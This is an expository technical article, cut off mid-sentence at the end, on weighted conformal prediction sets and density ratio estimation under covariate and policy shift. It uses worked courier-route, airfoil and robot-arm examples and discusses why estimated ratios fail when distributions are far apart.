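# Density ratio estimation for prediction sets under covariate and policy shift, and why it fails in large action spaces

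## Why prediction sets need a density ratio when the policy changes

A prediction set is a set of possible outcomes that a statistical method gives instead of a single prediction. If a model predicts that a parcel will arrive in 40 minutes, the set might be everything from 28 to 52 minutes. The set's coverage is the probability that it contains the true outcome. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, builds these sets around the output of any predictive model and guarantees their coverage with very few assumptions about the data.

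The guarantee for a prediction set assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the past cases on which the analyst measured the model's errors. This assumption fails when the policy, the rule that chooses actions, changes. After a courier firm adopts new routing software, or a laboratory retrains the program that proposes its next molecules, the recorded errors come from a mix of actions that is no longer in use. The standard repair is to weight each past case by its density ratio, which is how many times as likely the case is under the new policy as under the old one. The right ratios restore the guarantee. Finding them can be trivial (two routes with known frequencies) or close to impossible (all proteins of a given length), and much of the difficulty grows with the number of possible actions.

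### Split conformal prediction

In split conformal prediction, the simplest version, the analyst fits a model f on one part of the data and keeps the other part, the calibration data, for measuring errors. Each of the n calibration points gets a score, a number for how badly the actual outcome fits the model's prediction. For a numerical outcome the usual score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|. To get coverage of 1 − α (so α = 0.2 for 80%), the analyst sorts the scores and takes as threshold the k-th smallest, where

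k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

The prediction set for a new input x contains every outcome whose score is at most the threshold. With absolute errors as scores, this is the interval f(x) ± threshold. If k is larger than n, there are too few calibration points for a finite threshold, and the set contains every outcome. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) states the coverage guarantee for any model and any n, so a model that fits badly makes the sets wider but does not lower the guaranteed coverage.

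The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that the calibration points and the test point are equally likely to have arrived in any order. (Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.) The test score is therefore equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the scores are sorted from smallest to largest, so it is among the first k with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The test score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores exactly when it does not exceed the k-th smallest of the other n, so the analyst can set the unknown test score to infinity and compute the threshold from the calibration scores. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, prove this as a lemma and also show that, without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

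This coverage is an average over test points and over the calibration samples that the analyst might have drawn, but the analyst has only one calibration sample. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that with continuous scores and a large sample, the deployed set falls short of its nominal coverage about half the time, usually by a little. Average coverage also doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular kind of input. A method can cover every easy case and only half of the hard ones and still meet its target if the hard cases are rare enough.

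### What a new policy breaks

Prediction sets can lose coverage when the mix of inputs changes between calibration and deployment. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of inputs, one with low scores and one with high scores. If the low-scoring group is more common in the calibration data than in deployment, the calibration scores are too low overall, so the threshold is too low and the sets cover less than they should. This happens even though the model and the way outcomes arise have not changed. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) makes the same point about world models, which predict the next observation from the current state and a chosen action. A change of policy can make their error bars wrong even when the physics and the predictor stay the same.

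The calibration data come from the source distribution, P, and the deployment data come from the target distribution, Q. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes given an input stays the same. Policy shift is a change in the rule that chooses actions, which alters the actions and everything that follows from them. For a single prediction, a policy shift is a covariate shift if the input x includes both the state and the action, and the same action in the same state still has the same distribution of outcomes.

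There is some reason to expect the shift to hurt, because a new policy is usually optimised against a model's estimates. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the "optimizer's curse", in which the options that look best among many uncertain ones are disproportionately those whose value the model has overestimated. An optimised policy therefore tends to put its probability on actions where the model errs, which are the actions with large scores.

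If the analyst ignores the shift, the probability that the set contains the outcome falls by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, and "the set contains the outcome" is one such event. When the new policy behaves very differently from the old one, the bound guarantees almost no coverage.

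### A target average from source data

The repair rests on one line of algebra. Write p(z) and q(z) for the probabilities of a case z under the source and target distributions, and w(z) = q(z)/p(z) for the density ratio, which the literature also calls the likelihood ratio or the importance weight. For any quantity f(z),

E_Q[f(Z)] = Σ q(z) f(z) = Σ p(z) · (q(z)/p(z)) · f(z) = E_P[w(Z) f(Z)].

An average over the target distribution equals an average over the source distribution with each case weighted by w. For continuous data, integrals and densities replace the sums and probabilities. If f(z) is 1 when the score of z is at most t and 0 otherwise, the left side is the share of target scores up to t. The analyst can approximate the right side from the old calibration data, without observing any outcomes under the new policy.

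There seems to be a catch, because a case z includes its outcome y and nobody knows the outcome when the prediction is due. Covariate shift removes the catch. If both distributions share the same rule K(y | x) for how outcomes arise, then

w(x, y) = q(x) K(y | x) / (p(x) K(y | x)) = q(x)/p(x),

and the ratio depends on the input alone. Mittal and Gupta prove this in general form and draw the practical moral, which is that x has to contain enough information for K really to stay the same. Leave out a variable that influences both the choice of action and the outcome, and the cancellation fails.

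Other shared parts of the distributions cancel in the same way. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of a study in which ancestry influences a long list of genetic measurements, and the measurements influence life expectancy. If the new population differs only in its mix of ancestries, the ratio for the whole genetic record reduces to the ratio for ancestry, which is far easier to estimate. The difficulty depends on the part of the distribution that changed, however large the rest of the input is.

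### The weighted quantile

The identity applies to exact averages, but conformal prediction needs a guarantee for finite samples. Tibshirani and colleagues provided one with weighted conformal prediction, which sets the size of the prediction set using a quantile of the calibration scores, each weighted by its density ratio.

To see why it works, imagine the n calibration points and the test point shuffled together in one pile. Which of them is the test point? When nothing has shifted, each has the same chance, 1/(n + 1). Otherwise, consider the arrangement in which zᵢ is the test point. Its probability is q(zᵢ) times the product of p over all the other points, and that equals w(zᵢ) times the product of p over the whole pile. The last product does not depend on which point one singles out, so it cancels, and zᵢ is the test point with probability w(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all n + 1 ratios.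 The argument about places in a line then goes through as before with unequal chances. For a test input x, calibration point i gets the weight

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

and the test point gets w(x) divided by the same sum. The threshold is the smallest number t such that the calibration points with scores up to t carry a total weight of at least 1 − α. The test point's own weight sits at infinity, since its score is unknown and the proof allows the analyst to treat it as infinite. Set every ratio to 1 and the ordinary split conformal threshold reappears.

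The threshold now varies with the test input, because w(x) appears in the formula's denominator. It is finite only when the calibration ratios add up to at least (1 − α)/α times w(x), which is four times w(x) for 80% coverage and nine times for 90%. An input that the new policy favours heavily can therefore have an infinite threshold even when the calibration set looks adequate. The analyst needs the ratio only up to a constant factor, since any factor common to all the points cancels. According to Tibshirani and colleagues, coverage also no longer has a useful upper bound without further conditions on the ratios, because one point can hold a large share of the total weight and the threshold can't include only part of it. Weighted sets can therefore have much higher coverage than the analyst asked for.

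Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that anything that can occur under the target distribution can also occur under the source distribution. Recent work on weighted calibration, such as *KMM-CP* (2026), writes this condition as Q ≪ P. The reverse need not hold, because if the old policy took actions that the new one never takes, those calibration points simply get a ratio of zero. But if the new policy takes an action that the old one never took, p is zero where q is not, the ratio is infinite, and no reweighting of the old data can supply the missing errors. To prevent this, either the old policy must occasionally try every action during data collection, or the new policy must be limited to actions the old one took. Even when overlap holds, an action that the old policy took once in a million decisions may not appear in a calibration set of ordinary size.

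### States and actions

For a policy, the ratio has a structure worth pulling apart. Mittal and Gupta write the probability of a state s, an action a and an outcome y as a product of three terms, where d is the distribution of the states in which the policy finds itself and π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses a in state s:

P: d_old(s) · π_old(a | s) · K(y | s, a)

Q: d_new(s) · π_new(a | s) · K(y | s, a)

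Dividing one by the other removes K and leaves

w(s, a) = (d_new(s)/d_old(s)) · (π_new(a | s)/π_old(a | s)),

a state factor times an action factor.

The action factor is much easier to determine than the state factor because it depends only on two policies that somebody designed. Prinster and colleagues point out that an agent knows how each candidate policy would distribute its actions, even though it does not know what effect an action will have. The state factor depends on those effects, since earlier actions influence later states. For a single decision from the same population of states, d_new equals d_old, so the state factor is 1 and the action factor is the whole ratio. From the second decision onwards, the distribution of states also changes, and for a whole sequence of decisions the action factors multiply.

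If the new policy always picks the same action in a given state, the action factor is zero for every calibration point whose logged action differs from that choice. For the other points, it is one divided by the old policy's probability of the logged action. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) calibrates this way, keeping only the logged decisions that match the learned policy and weighting them using the old policy's probabilities, or estimates of those probabilities if they weren't recorded.

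### Two routes and ten deliveries

Suppose a courier firm has two routes. The old software sends 80% of trips down route A and 20% down route B, whatever the parcel, and the new software reverses the shares. The orders stay the same, so the density ratio reduces to the action factor, which is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a trip on A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a trip on B. The firm wants 80% coverage and has ten calibration trips. On the eight A trips, the model missed the delivery time by 1, 2, ..., 8 minutes, and on the two B trips it missed by 12 and 15 minutes.

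Without weights, k is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, rounded up to 9, and the ninth smallest score is 12. If these ten trips are typical of their routes, an interval of ±12 minutes covers every trip on A and half of those on B. Coverage is therefore 90% under the old software and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, under the new software.

Weighting each calibration score by its density ratio gives a total weight of 8 × 0.25 + 2 × 4 = 10. A test trip on A adds 0.25 to this total, and one on B adds 4. For each score, the table gives the share of the total weight on calibration scores up to that value. The threshold is the score at which a column first reaches 0.80.

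| Scores up to | Unweighted | Test trip on A | Test trip on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 12 minutes | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 15 minutes | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| infinity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a trip on A the threshold is 15 minutes, even though no trip on A missed by more than 8, because the guarantee holds on average over trips under the new software, and most of those trips go by B. For a trip on B the threshold is infinite, so the prediction set contains every possible delivery time. This set is valid but useless, which is reasonable because two trips are too few to establish where the worst fifth of B trips begins. Pournaderi studies a common variant that leaves out the test point's weight. It would give 15 minutes for both routes here, but it loses the finite-sample guarantee. The threshold for B is infinite whenever three or fewer of the ten trips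 went by B, which happens in about 88% of such samples.

Effective sample size measures the shortage. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and it is roughly the number of equally weighted points that the weighted sample is worth. Here that is 10²/(8 × 0.0625 + 2 × 16) = 100/32.5, or about 3. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that it equals the full sample size when all weights are equal and drops towards 1 when one weight dominates.

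If the firm has 100 trips in the same proportions, ten for each original trip, the calibration ratios add up to 100. A test trip on B brings the total to 104, so the calibration scores carry 96% of the weight. The threshold for B becomes finite, at 15 minutes. The effective sample size rises to about 31, but its share of the sample stays the same because that share depends only on the shift. It is about one divided by the average squared ratio under the source distribution, here 1/3.25.

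*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) traces the formula to a 1992 derivation by Kong and examines the approximations behind it, one of which drops a remainder term that Kong and his co-authors admitted might not be negligible. The formula can also overstate how much a sample tells us about a new policy. Ten trips under the old software include no trip on B about 11% of the time. All ten ratios are then 0.25, so the weights are equal and the formula gives an effective sample size of 10, even though the sample holds no information on the route that most couriers will take. The conformal threshold avoids this error because its calculation includes the test point's own weight, which is 4 for B and makes the threshold infinite.

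With only two routes, the firm could avoid the density ratio by calibrating each route separately, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. The shares of A and B would then not matter, but the firm would need enough trips on each route. When the actions are sentences or molecules, this approach fails because almost every action the new policy can take has no calibration point of its own. Weighting lets the analyst pool data across actions, but it requires the density ratio.

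### Three separate difficulties

In the courier example, we knew both frequencies and could increase the number of trips from ten to a hundred as needed. Real cases can fail in different ways, which are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies.

Even someone who owns both policies may be unable to compute their densities. Prinster and colleagues note that for sequences it is generally infeasible to compute the normalising constant, the sum by which a positive function is divided to make it a probability distribution, unless the model builds the sequence in convenient steps, such as one symbol at a time. The constant cancels in the weighted quantile if it is the same for every point, but a policy that responds to its context usually has a different constant for each context, and these do not cancel.

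When the ratio cannot be computed, it can be estimated from samples, but according to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), it must be known exactly or approximated well for coverage to be correct. Prinster and colleagues call the estimation task ill-posed in high dimensions, a term for problems whose solution may not exist, may not be unique, or may change greatly when the data change slightly. Using an estimated ratio also makes the exact guarantee approximate (Mittal and Gupta bound the loss of coverage by a total variation distance).

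Having too little effective data is a different matter again, since it remains when the ratio is exact. Large ratios leave the guarantee intact, as Mittal and Gupta stress, and do their damage by widening the sets or making them infinite. Pournaderi shows that part of this cost is unavoidable. For any rule that sets a threshold there are score distributions on which the coverage of the deployed set strays from its target by an amount of the order of

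√(E_P[w²] · α(1 − α)/n),

where E_P[w²], the average squared ratio, equals one plus a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the chi-squared divergence. The largest ratio on its own can be a poor guide. In Pournaderi's example a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training data and 1% of the test population; its ratio is about 21, yet the average squared ratio is only 1.2, lower than the 3.25 of the two courier routes, where no ratio exceeds 4.

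The KL divergence, another common measure of shift, is the average log density ratio under the target distribution. For the two routes it is 0.2 × ln 0.25 + 0.8 × ln 4, or 0.83 nats, and their total variation distance is 0.6. A language model that writes one token at a time gives an exact probability for every sentence it produces, so the density ratio between two such models doesn't have to be estimated. But small changes at each token add up over hundreds of tokens, and the weighted calibration set can end up with an effective sample size of about one.

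## Airfoil noise and a robot arm: shifts whose ratio can be estimated

When there are only a few inputs and the shift is smooth, an analyst can often estimate the density ratio well enough to restore coverage. Tibshirani and colleagues showed this on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, which are wing sections. Their model predicts the sound level from five inputs: frequency, angle of attack, chord length, air speed, and the thickness of the slowed layer of air on the suction side. It uses the logarithms of frequency and thickness.

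They ran the experiment 5,000 times. Each time they split the measurements at random, fitted a linear regression to one quarter, computed calibration scores on another quarter (about 376 measurements) and kept the remaining half for testing. To create a shift, they drew a second test set from the test half, with replacement, picking each measurement with probability proportional to

w(x) = exp(x₅ − x₁),

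where x₁ is the log frequency and x₅ the log thickness. The second test set therefore has more low frequencies and thick layers. The spread of the noise level varies with these two inputs, so the shift could be expected to matter. Each measurement kept its own outcome, which makes this a covariate shift, and w is its density ratio up to a constant.

For 90% prediction sets, the ordinary method covered 90.2% of the unshifted test points on average, but only 82.2% of the shifted ones. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage on the shifted points to 90.8%. Ratios estimated by logistic regression and by random forests (collections of decision trees whose predictions are combined) each gave 91.0% coverage.

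Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weights than without, and Tibshirani and colleagues traced this to the smaller effective sample size under weighting. When they ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with the number of calibration points reduced to that effective size, coverage varied almost as much as it had with weights. The weighted intervals were still longer than the intervals from this smaller sample, because the regression was fit to source data without adjusting for the shift.

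### From a classifier to a ratio

Both estimates came from classifiers. The method needs inputs from the source and target distributions but no target outcomes, so an analyst can use it as soon as the new inputs arrive.

Take n source inputs and m target inputs. Label the source inputs 0 and the target inputs 1, mix them, and train a classifier to give the probability h(x) that an input x has the label 1. In the mixture, source points at x occur in proportion to n·p(x) and target points in proportion to m·q(x). The best possible classifier therefore gives the probability

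η(x) = m·q(x) / (n·p(x) + m·q(x)),

and its odds are

η(x)/(1 − η(x)) = (m/n) · q(x)/p(x) = (m/n) · w(x).

The factor m/n cancels in the weighted quantile, so the analyst can use the odds as they are.

We can check this with the courier firm's two routes. Of 100 trips under the old software, 80 took route A, compared with 20 of 100 under the new software. A trip on A therefore has a 0.2 probability of coming from the new software, or odds of 0.25. For route B, the probability is 0.8 and the odds are 4. These odds equal the two density ratios given earlier.

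Turning probabilities into odds magnifies errors when the probability is near one. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to odds of 19 and 99, so a classifier that gives 0.99 where 0.95 is right loses hardly any accuracy but overstates the ratio about fivefold. In the airfoil experiment, the random forests gave a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, which made the ratio infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues avoided this by limiting the forests' probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

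Logistic regression had an advantage here because it assumes that the log odds are a linear function of the inputs, and the true log ratio is x₅ − x₁ plus a constant. Random forests, which don't make this assumption, reached the same average coverage, but their intervals varied more in length and were sometimes much longer. When Tibshirani and colleagues removed the shift, so that the true ratio was 1 everywhere, logistic regression behaved almost exactly like the unweighted method, while the forests' weights still differed from 1 and made coverage slightly more variable.

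### A robot arm that starts making larger movements

Mittal and Gupta tried the same method on a policy-like shift, using recordings of a Franka robot arm. They had 192 transitions (steps from one camera frame to the next) from 15 episodes in which the arm picked up, pushed or folded objects. The predictor was DINO-WM, a world model that other researchers had trained and released, and that Mittal and Gupta used unchanged. It takes two recent camera frames and the arm's movements, and predicts a numerical summary of the next frame. The score is the root-mean-square error between the predicted summary and the summary of the recorded frame.

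To build the shift, they ranked the transitions by how far the action moved the arm and scaled the ranks to run from −1 to 1. With g for this scaled rank, the two distributions over the 192 transitions are

P ∝ exp(−λg) and Q ∝ exp(λg), so w = exp(2λg).

The source distribution puts more weight on small movements, and the target distribution puts more on large ones. λ sets the strength of the shift. At its largest value, 1.5, the ratio ranges from about 0.05 to 20.

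Mittal and Gupta chose g without looking at the model's errors, but g has a correlation of 0.80 with the score. The model predicts large movements badly, so a shift towards them is about as harmful as a shift in one feature could be.

They estimated the ratio with a logistic regression on g, using a sample separate from the calibration data and limiting the predicted probabilities to the range 0.05 to 0.95. They then drew 500 calibration transitions from P and 10,000 test transitions from Q, and repeated the procedure 50 times. The table gives average coverage for 90% sets, and its last column gives the effective sample size with the learned ratio, before any clipping.

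| λ | Distance between P and Q (total variation) | No weights | True ratio | Learned ratio | Learned ratio, clipped at 5 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 63.7% | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

At the strongest shift, ordinary 90% sets covered just over half of outcomes. Weighting by the learned ratio did as well as weighting by the true ratio at every shift strength, but it required wider sets. At λ = 1.5, the average threshold was 1.28 with the learned ratio and 0.94 without weights. No threshold was infinite. For 90% coverage, a finite threshold requires the calibration points' ratios to add up to at least 9 times the test point's ratio, which is 180 for a test point with a ratio of 20. The ratios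 of the 500 calibration points add up to about 500, since the ratio averages 1 under the source distribution.

As the effective sample size falls from 500 to 73, coverage varies more from one calibration sample to another, though its average hardly changes. The confidence intervals that Mittal and Gupta publish imply that the standard deviation of coverage across repetitions was about 1.4 percentage points without a shift and nearly 5 points at the strongest shift. At that shift, a single calibration sample could easily give 86% coverage even with the correct ratio.

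Pournaderi calculates how far to raise the nominal level so that a chosen share of calibration samples give the target coverage. This takes a lot of data even when the ratio is known. If no ratio exceeds 4 and the analyst wants 95% coverage from 95% of calibration samples, one of his bounds requires at least 1,100 calibration points. With fewer, the raised level would reach 100% and the prediction set would contain every possible outcome.

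### The coverage penalty for an estimated ratio

How much coverage can an error in the ratio cost? Mittal and Gupta's answer starts from the fact that an estimated ratio ŵ, even a bad one, is the exact ratio for some target distribution. Call this distribution Q̂. Its density is

q̂(x) = p(x) · ŵ(x)/Z, where Z = E_P[ŵ(X)].

The constant Z cancels in the weighted quantile, so a set built with ŵ has coverage of at least 1 − α for test points from Q̂. The actual test points come from Q, and the same bound as for an ignored shift limits the loss of coverage to the total variation distance between Q and Q̂:

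coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − TV(Q, Q̂).

The argument requires the analyst to fit ŵ on data separate from the calibration sample. (The airfoil experiment did not meet this condition, since its classifiers trained on the same calibration inputs that they went on to weight.)

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, had already proved this guarantee in a form that contains the ratio itself. The total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference between two densities. Q and Q̂ also share the same distribution of outcomes given an input, so only the inputs count. If the analyst rescales ŵ to average 1 under the source distribution, then

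coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − ½ · E_P|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

Mittal and Gupta also give a version without rescaling, which lacks the factor ½ because an error in the overall scale of ŵ can be as large as the average error.

Suppose the courier firm believes that the new software sends 70% of trips down B, when the true share is 80%. Its estimated ratios are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for A and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for B, while the true ones are 0.25 and 4. The penalty is ½ × (0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.1, which equals the difference between the true and estimated shares of B. Sets with a nominal level of 80% therefore cover at least 70% of the outcomes.

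Lei and Candès also bound coverage from above. If the scores have no ties and the ratios are not too heavy-tailed, coverage exceeds the nominal level by at most the same penalty plus a term that shrinks as the calibration set grows. An analyst therefore cannot reach the target merely by using enormous prediction sets.

The penalty is a worst case over all possible scores, and a wrong ratio often reduces coverage by less. Lei and Candès prove that the loss can be almost zero when the underlying model is good. Their scores measure how far an outcome falls outside a predicted range, for example from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the model gets these percentiles right for every input, about 90% of outcomes fall inside the range at every input, and the threshold is near zero under any reasonable weights. Coverage is therefore approximately right if either the ratio or the percentiles are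 accurate, a property called double robustness.

For the robot arm, the learned Q̂ differed from Q by 0.7 to 0.9% in total variation, which guarantees coverage of at least 89.1% at every shift. But Mittal and Gupta could compute this distance only because they had written down both distributions over a pool of 192 transitions. An analyst who has to estimate the ratio does not know Q, so cannot calculate it.

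### A guarantee from the classifier's error

The analyst does know how well the classifier performs, so Mittal and Gupta also derive a penalty from its log loss, which is the average of minus the log probability that it gives to the correct label. The regret Δ is the amount by which this loss exceeds that of the best possible classifier. They prove that

E_P|w − ŵ| ≤ (1/(ργ)) · √(Δ/2),

where ρ is the share of target inputs in the training data and γ is the smallest value that 1 − h(x) can take.

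The proof compares the true odds with the estimated ones. At x they differ by |η − h| / ((1 − η)(1 − h)), which could be very large because both factors in the denominator can be small. But averaging over the source distribution cancels the factor 1 − η, since source points make up a share 1 − η of the mixture at x. The other factor, 1 − h, is at least γ. Pinsker's inequality, which relates log loss to errors in probability, limits the average of |η − h| to √(Δ/2).

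In the robot-arm experiment ρ was 0.5 and γ was 0.05, so the multiplier 1/(ργ) is 40. The classifier was nearly perfect, with a regret below 0.0001 nats, but the bound guarantees only 66.5 to 72.4% coverage, depending on the shift. Actual coverage was above 90%. Most of the gap arises because the bound uses 0.05 for every 1 − h(x), when most of these values are far larger.

Outside a controlled experiment, the regret is also unknown, because nobody knows the loss of the best possible classifier. Mittal and Gupta give an inequality that bounds the regret from a finite sample if the analyst picks from a fixed list of classifiers that includes the best one. With 100 classifiers on the list, 95% confidence, and the same ρ and γ, keeping the penalty below five percentage points would require about 15 trillion training inputs. A good log loss is some reason to trust the ratio, but this bound is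 far too loose to turn it into a usable coverage guarantee.

### What clipping does to coverage

Under the strongest shift, Mittal and Gupta clipped the learned ratio at 5. This recovered some of the lost effective sample size, raising it from 73 to 125, but coverage fell from 90.9% to 83.8%.

The clipped ratio is the exact ratio for a different target distribution, one that was 18.7% away from Q in total variation, up from 0.9% before clipping. At λ = 1.5 the ratio exceeds 5 wherever g is above about 0.54. These large movements make up roughly half of the target probability and are the ones the model predicts worst, so clipping reduced the weight of the calibration points that mattered most. At λ = 0.5 no true ratio exceeds 2.7, and clipping made no difference. At λ = 1 the largest is 7.4, and the loss from clipping was one percentage point.

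Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, show how to measure this loss and correct for it. For a limit B, they define the clipping bias as

Δ_B = E_P[max(w(X) − B, 0)] = 1 − E_P[min(w(X), B)].

The two expressions are equal because w averages 1 under the source distribution. The second is easy to estimate by averaging the learned clipped ratio over a sample of source inputs and subtracting the result from 1. The analyst then restores coverage by running weighted conformal prediction at a higher nominal level.

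This correction works only if the bias is smaller than the share of outcomes that the sets may miss. A limit of 5 was too low for the robot arm's shift, because the bias is more than 18 percentage points, and adding that to 90% gives a level above 100%.

An example from Wang and Goel suits clipping much better. The target distribution is the source distribution with extra probability on one tiny region. If the extra probability is 5% and the region holds 0.01% of the source distribution, the ratio is about 501 inside the region and 0.95 outside it, and the effective sample size is only about 1/26 of the actual size. Clipping at 5 restores the effective sample size to almost the full size, with a bias just under 5 percentage points, so calibrating at 95% is enough to guarantee 90% coverage. The largest ratio here is 25 times the largest in the robot-arm experiment, but clipping does less harm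 because much less of the target probability lies above the limit.

The same example shows how estimation goes wrong. A calibration set of ordinary size might include no source point from the region, while the target sample includes several. Wang and Goel start from least-squares importance fitting, a method that estimates the ratio without a classifier by choosing the function f that minimises

½ · (average of f² over source inputs) − (average of f over target inputs).

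With unlimited data, this equals ½ · E_P[(f − w)²] minus a constant, so the true ratio is the best choice. But if the region has no source points, the first average does not limit f there, and the second keeps improving the objective as f grows.

As a remedy, Wang and Goel fit only functions that never exceed B, whereas Tibshirani and colleagues limited the forests' probabilities after training. The amount of data that Wang and Goel need then depends on B and no longer on how large the true ratios get. However, the fitting problem stops being convex, even for linear models, so an algorithm may not find the best solution. Prinster and colleagues limit the new policy itself. Where it would choose an action more than B times as often as the old policy, they cut its probability to B times the old one, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The clipped ratio therefore equals the true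 one up to a constant.

### Why these ratios were easy to learn

Mittal and Gupta's classifier only had to estimate a slope and an intercept. They gave it g, the one feature on which the density ratio depended, and the log ratio was linear in g with slope 2λ, which is the form logistic regression fits. Its average slopes were 0.00, 1.01, 2.00 and 3.01, where the true slopes were 0, 1, 2 and 3. An engineer who installs a new policy on a robot has two camera frames and seven movement values for each step, and usually cannot know which features of them determine the ratio or what form it takes.

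The experiment also guaranteed overlap, since both distributions covered the same 192 transitions and no ratio exceeded about 20. No new policy controlled the arm. One that did might make movements that aren't in the recordings, and over several steps it would also bring the arm into new states. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their guarantee covers one step at a time and requires target inputs to lie within the range of the source data.

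The airfoil experiment is somewhat stronger evidence, because its classifiers received all five inputs and had to learn that only two mattered. The random forests did this without assuming a form for the ratio. But five inputs is very few, and Tibshirani and colleagues call the example low-dimensional.

Estimating the ratio can still work with more inputs if the ratio varies little. Lei and Candès wanted to predict how patients would respond to a treatment, using data only from patients who had received it. The treated patients are the source distribution, all patients are the target, and the ratio is proportional to one divided by the probability of treatment. In simulations with 1,000 patients and up to 100 inputs, they estimated this probability with gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, and their 95% intervals had almost exactly the right coverage. The probability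 of treatment depended on a single input and always lay between 0.25 and 0.5, so no ratio exceeded 1.67. Ignoring the ratio could have lowered coverage by at most about nine percentage points.

In all three studies, the source and target samples also had many points in the same regions, which allows a classifier to estimate the odds. When two distributions are far apart, even a classifier of the correct form can estimate the ratio very poorly.

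## Two Gaussian distributions far apart: how classifiers misestimate the ratio

When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate their samples almost perfectly and still give a badly wrong density ratio. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann named this problem the density chasm in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020). Their simplest example uses one-dimensional data and a model of the right form with one unknown parameter, so neither a misspecified model nor high dimensionality can explain the failure.

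### One unknown number

The target distribution in the example is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of one millionth. The source distribution also has mean 0, but its standard deviation is 1. Their ratio is

w(x) = 10⁶ · exp(−c·x²), with c ≈ 5 × 10¹¹.

A case at zero is a million times as likely under the target, and the ratio drops below 1 about five millionths away from zero. Rhodes and colleagues fixed the factor 10⁶ at its true value and trained a classifier to estimate c, using 10,000 cases from each distribution. With unlimited data the classifier would recover c, because the logistic loss is lowest at the true log ratio (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022, *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*).

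The logistic loss is log(1 + 1/w) for a target case and log(1 + w) for a source case. Lowering c raises w, which reduces the loss on target cases and increases it on source cases. But the target cases all lie within a few millionths of zero, while the nearest of 10,000 source cases is typically about 0.0001 away, or a hundred target standard deviations. A c of about 3 billion already makes w negligible at that nearest source case. Raising c further reduces the loss there by almost nothing and slightly increases the loss on target cases, so the total loss is lowest at less than a hundredth of the true c. The average loss per case is around one millionth at both values of c, so a low loss does not reveal the error.

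The error is largest in the gap between the two samples. At x = 0.00002, the true ratio is below 10⁻⁸⁰, but the fitted ratio is about 330,000.

More data improves the estimate very slowly. Estimating c accurately requires source cases within about five millionths of zero, and only one source case in 240,000 lands there. Rhodes and colleagues found that the error fell only linearly as the sample grew exponentially. This happens because the nearest of n source cases lies at a distance proportional to 1/n, so the estimate of c grows roughly as n². Its logarithm, which they compared with the truth, therefore rises by about the same amount each time n increases tenfold.

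A shift in the mean causes a different error. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) uses two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means m and −m, for which the true log ratio is 2mx. If every target case in the sample is positive and every source case is negative, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so logistic regression has no finite best slope. The sample size needed to avoid this grows exponentially in m², and therefore in the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is 2m². About one case in 1,300 falls on the wrong side of zero when the divergence is 20 nats, and about one in eight billion when it is 80 nats.

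Rhodes and colleagues give a rule of thumb that classification usually works when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats. The rule is rough, since classification fails in their own example at only 13.3 nats. They relate it to McAllester and Stratos's theorem that lower bounds on the KL divergence based on density ratios are tight only if the sample size is exponential in the number of nats. For 20 nats, e²⁰ is about 485 million.

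### Distance and dimension

The distance between the distributions causes the failure, which occurs even in the first example, where there is only one dimension. Dimension matters because distance usually grows with it. For example, if the source is a standard normal distribution and the target shifts the mean of every coordinate by 0.5, each coordinate adds 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats to the KL divergence.

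| Coordinates | Distance between the means | KL divergence | Calibration cases per effective case, with the exact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.6 nats | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.5 nats | 148 |
| 80 | 4.5 | 10 nats | 485 million |
| 160 | 6.3 | 20 nats | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

If only one of the 160 coordinates shifted, the divergence would still be 0.125 nats, but the classifier would have more coefficients to estimate. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025), which builds the ratio from low-dimensional projections of the data, distinguishes this curse of dimensionality from the density chasm.

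For prediction sets, the last column of the table is the more urgent problem. The effective sample size is about n divided by the average squared ratio, and for any two distributions

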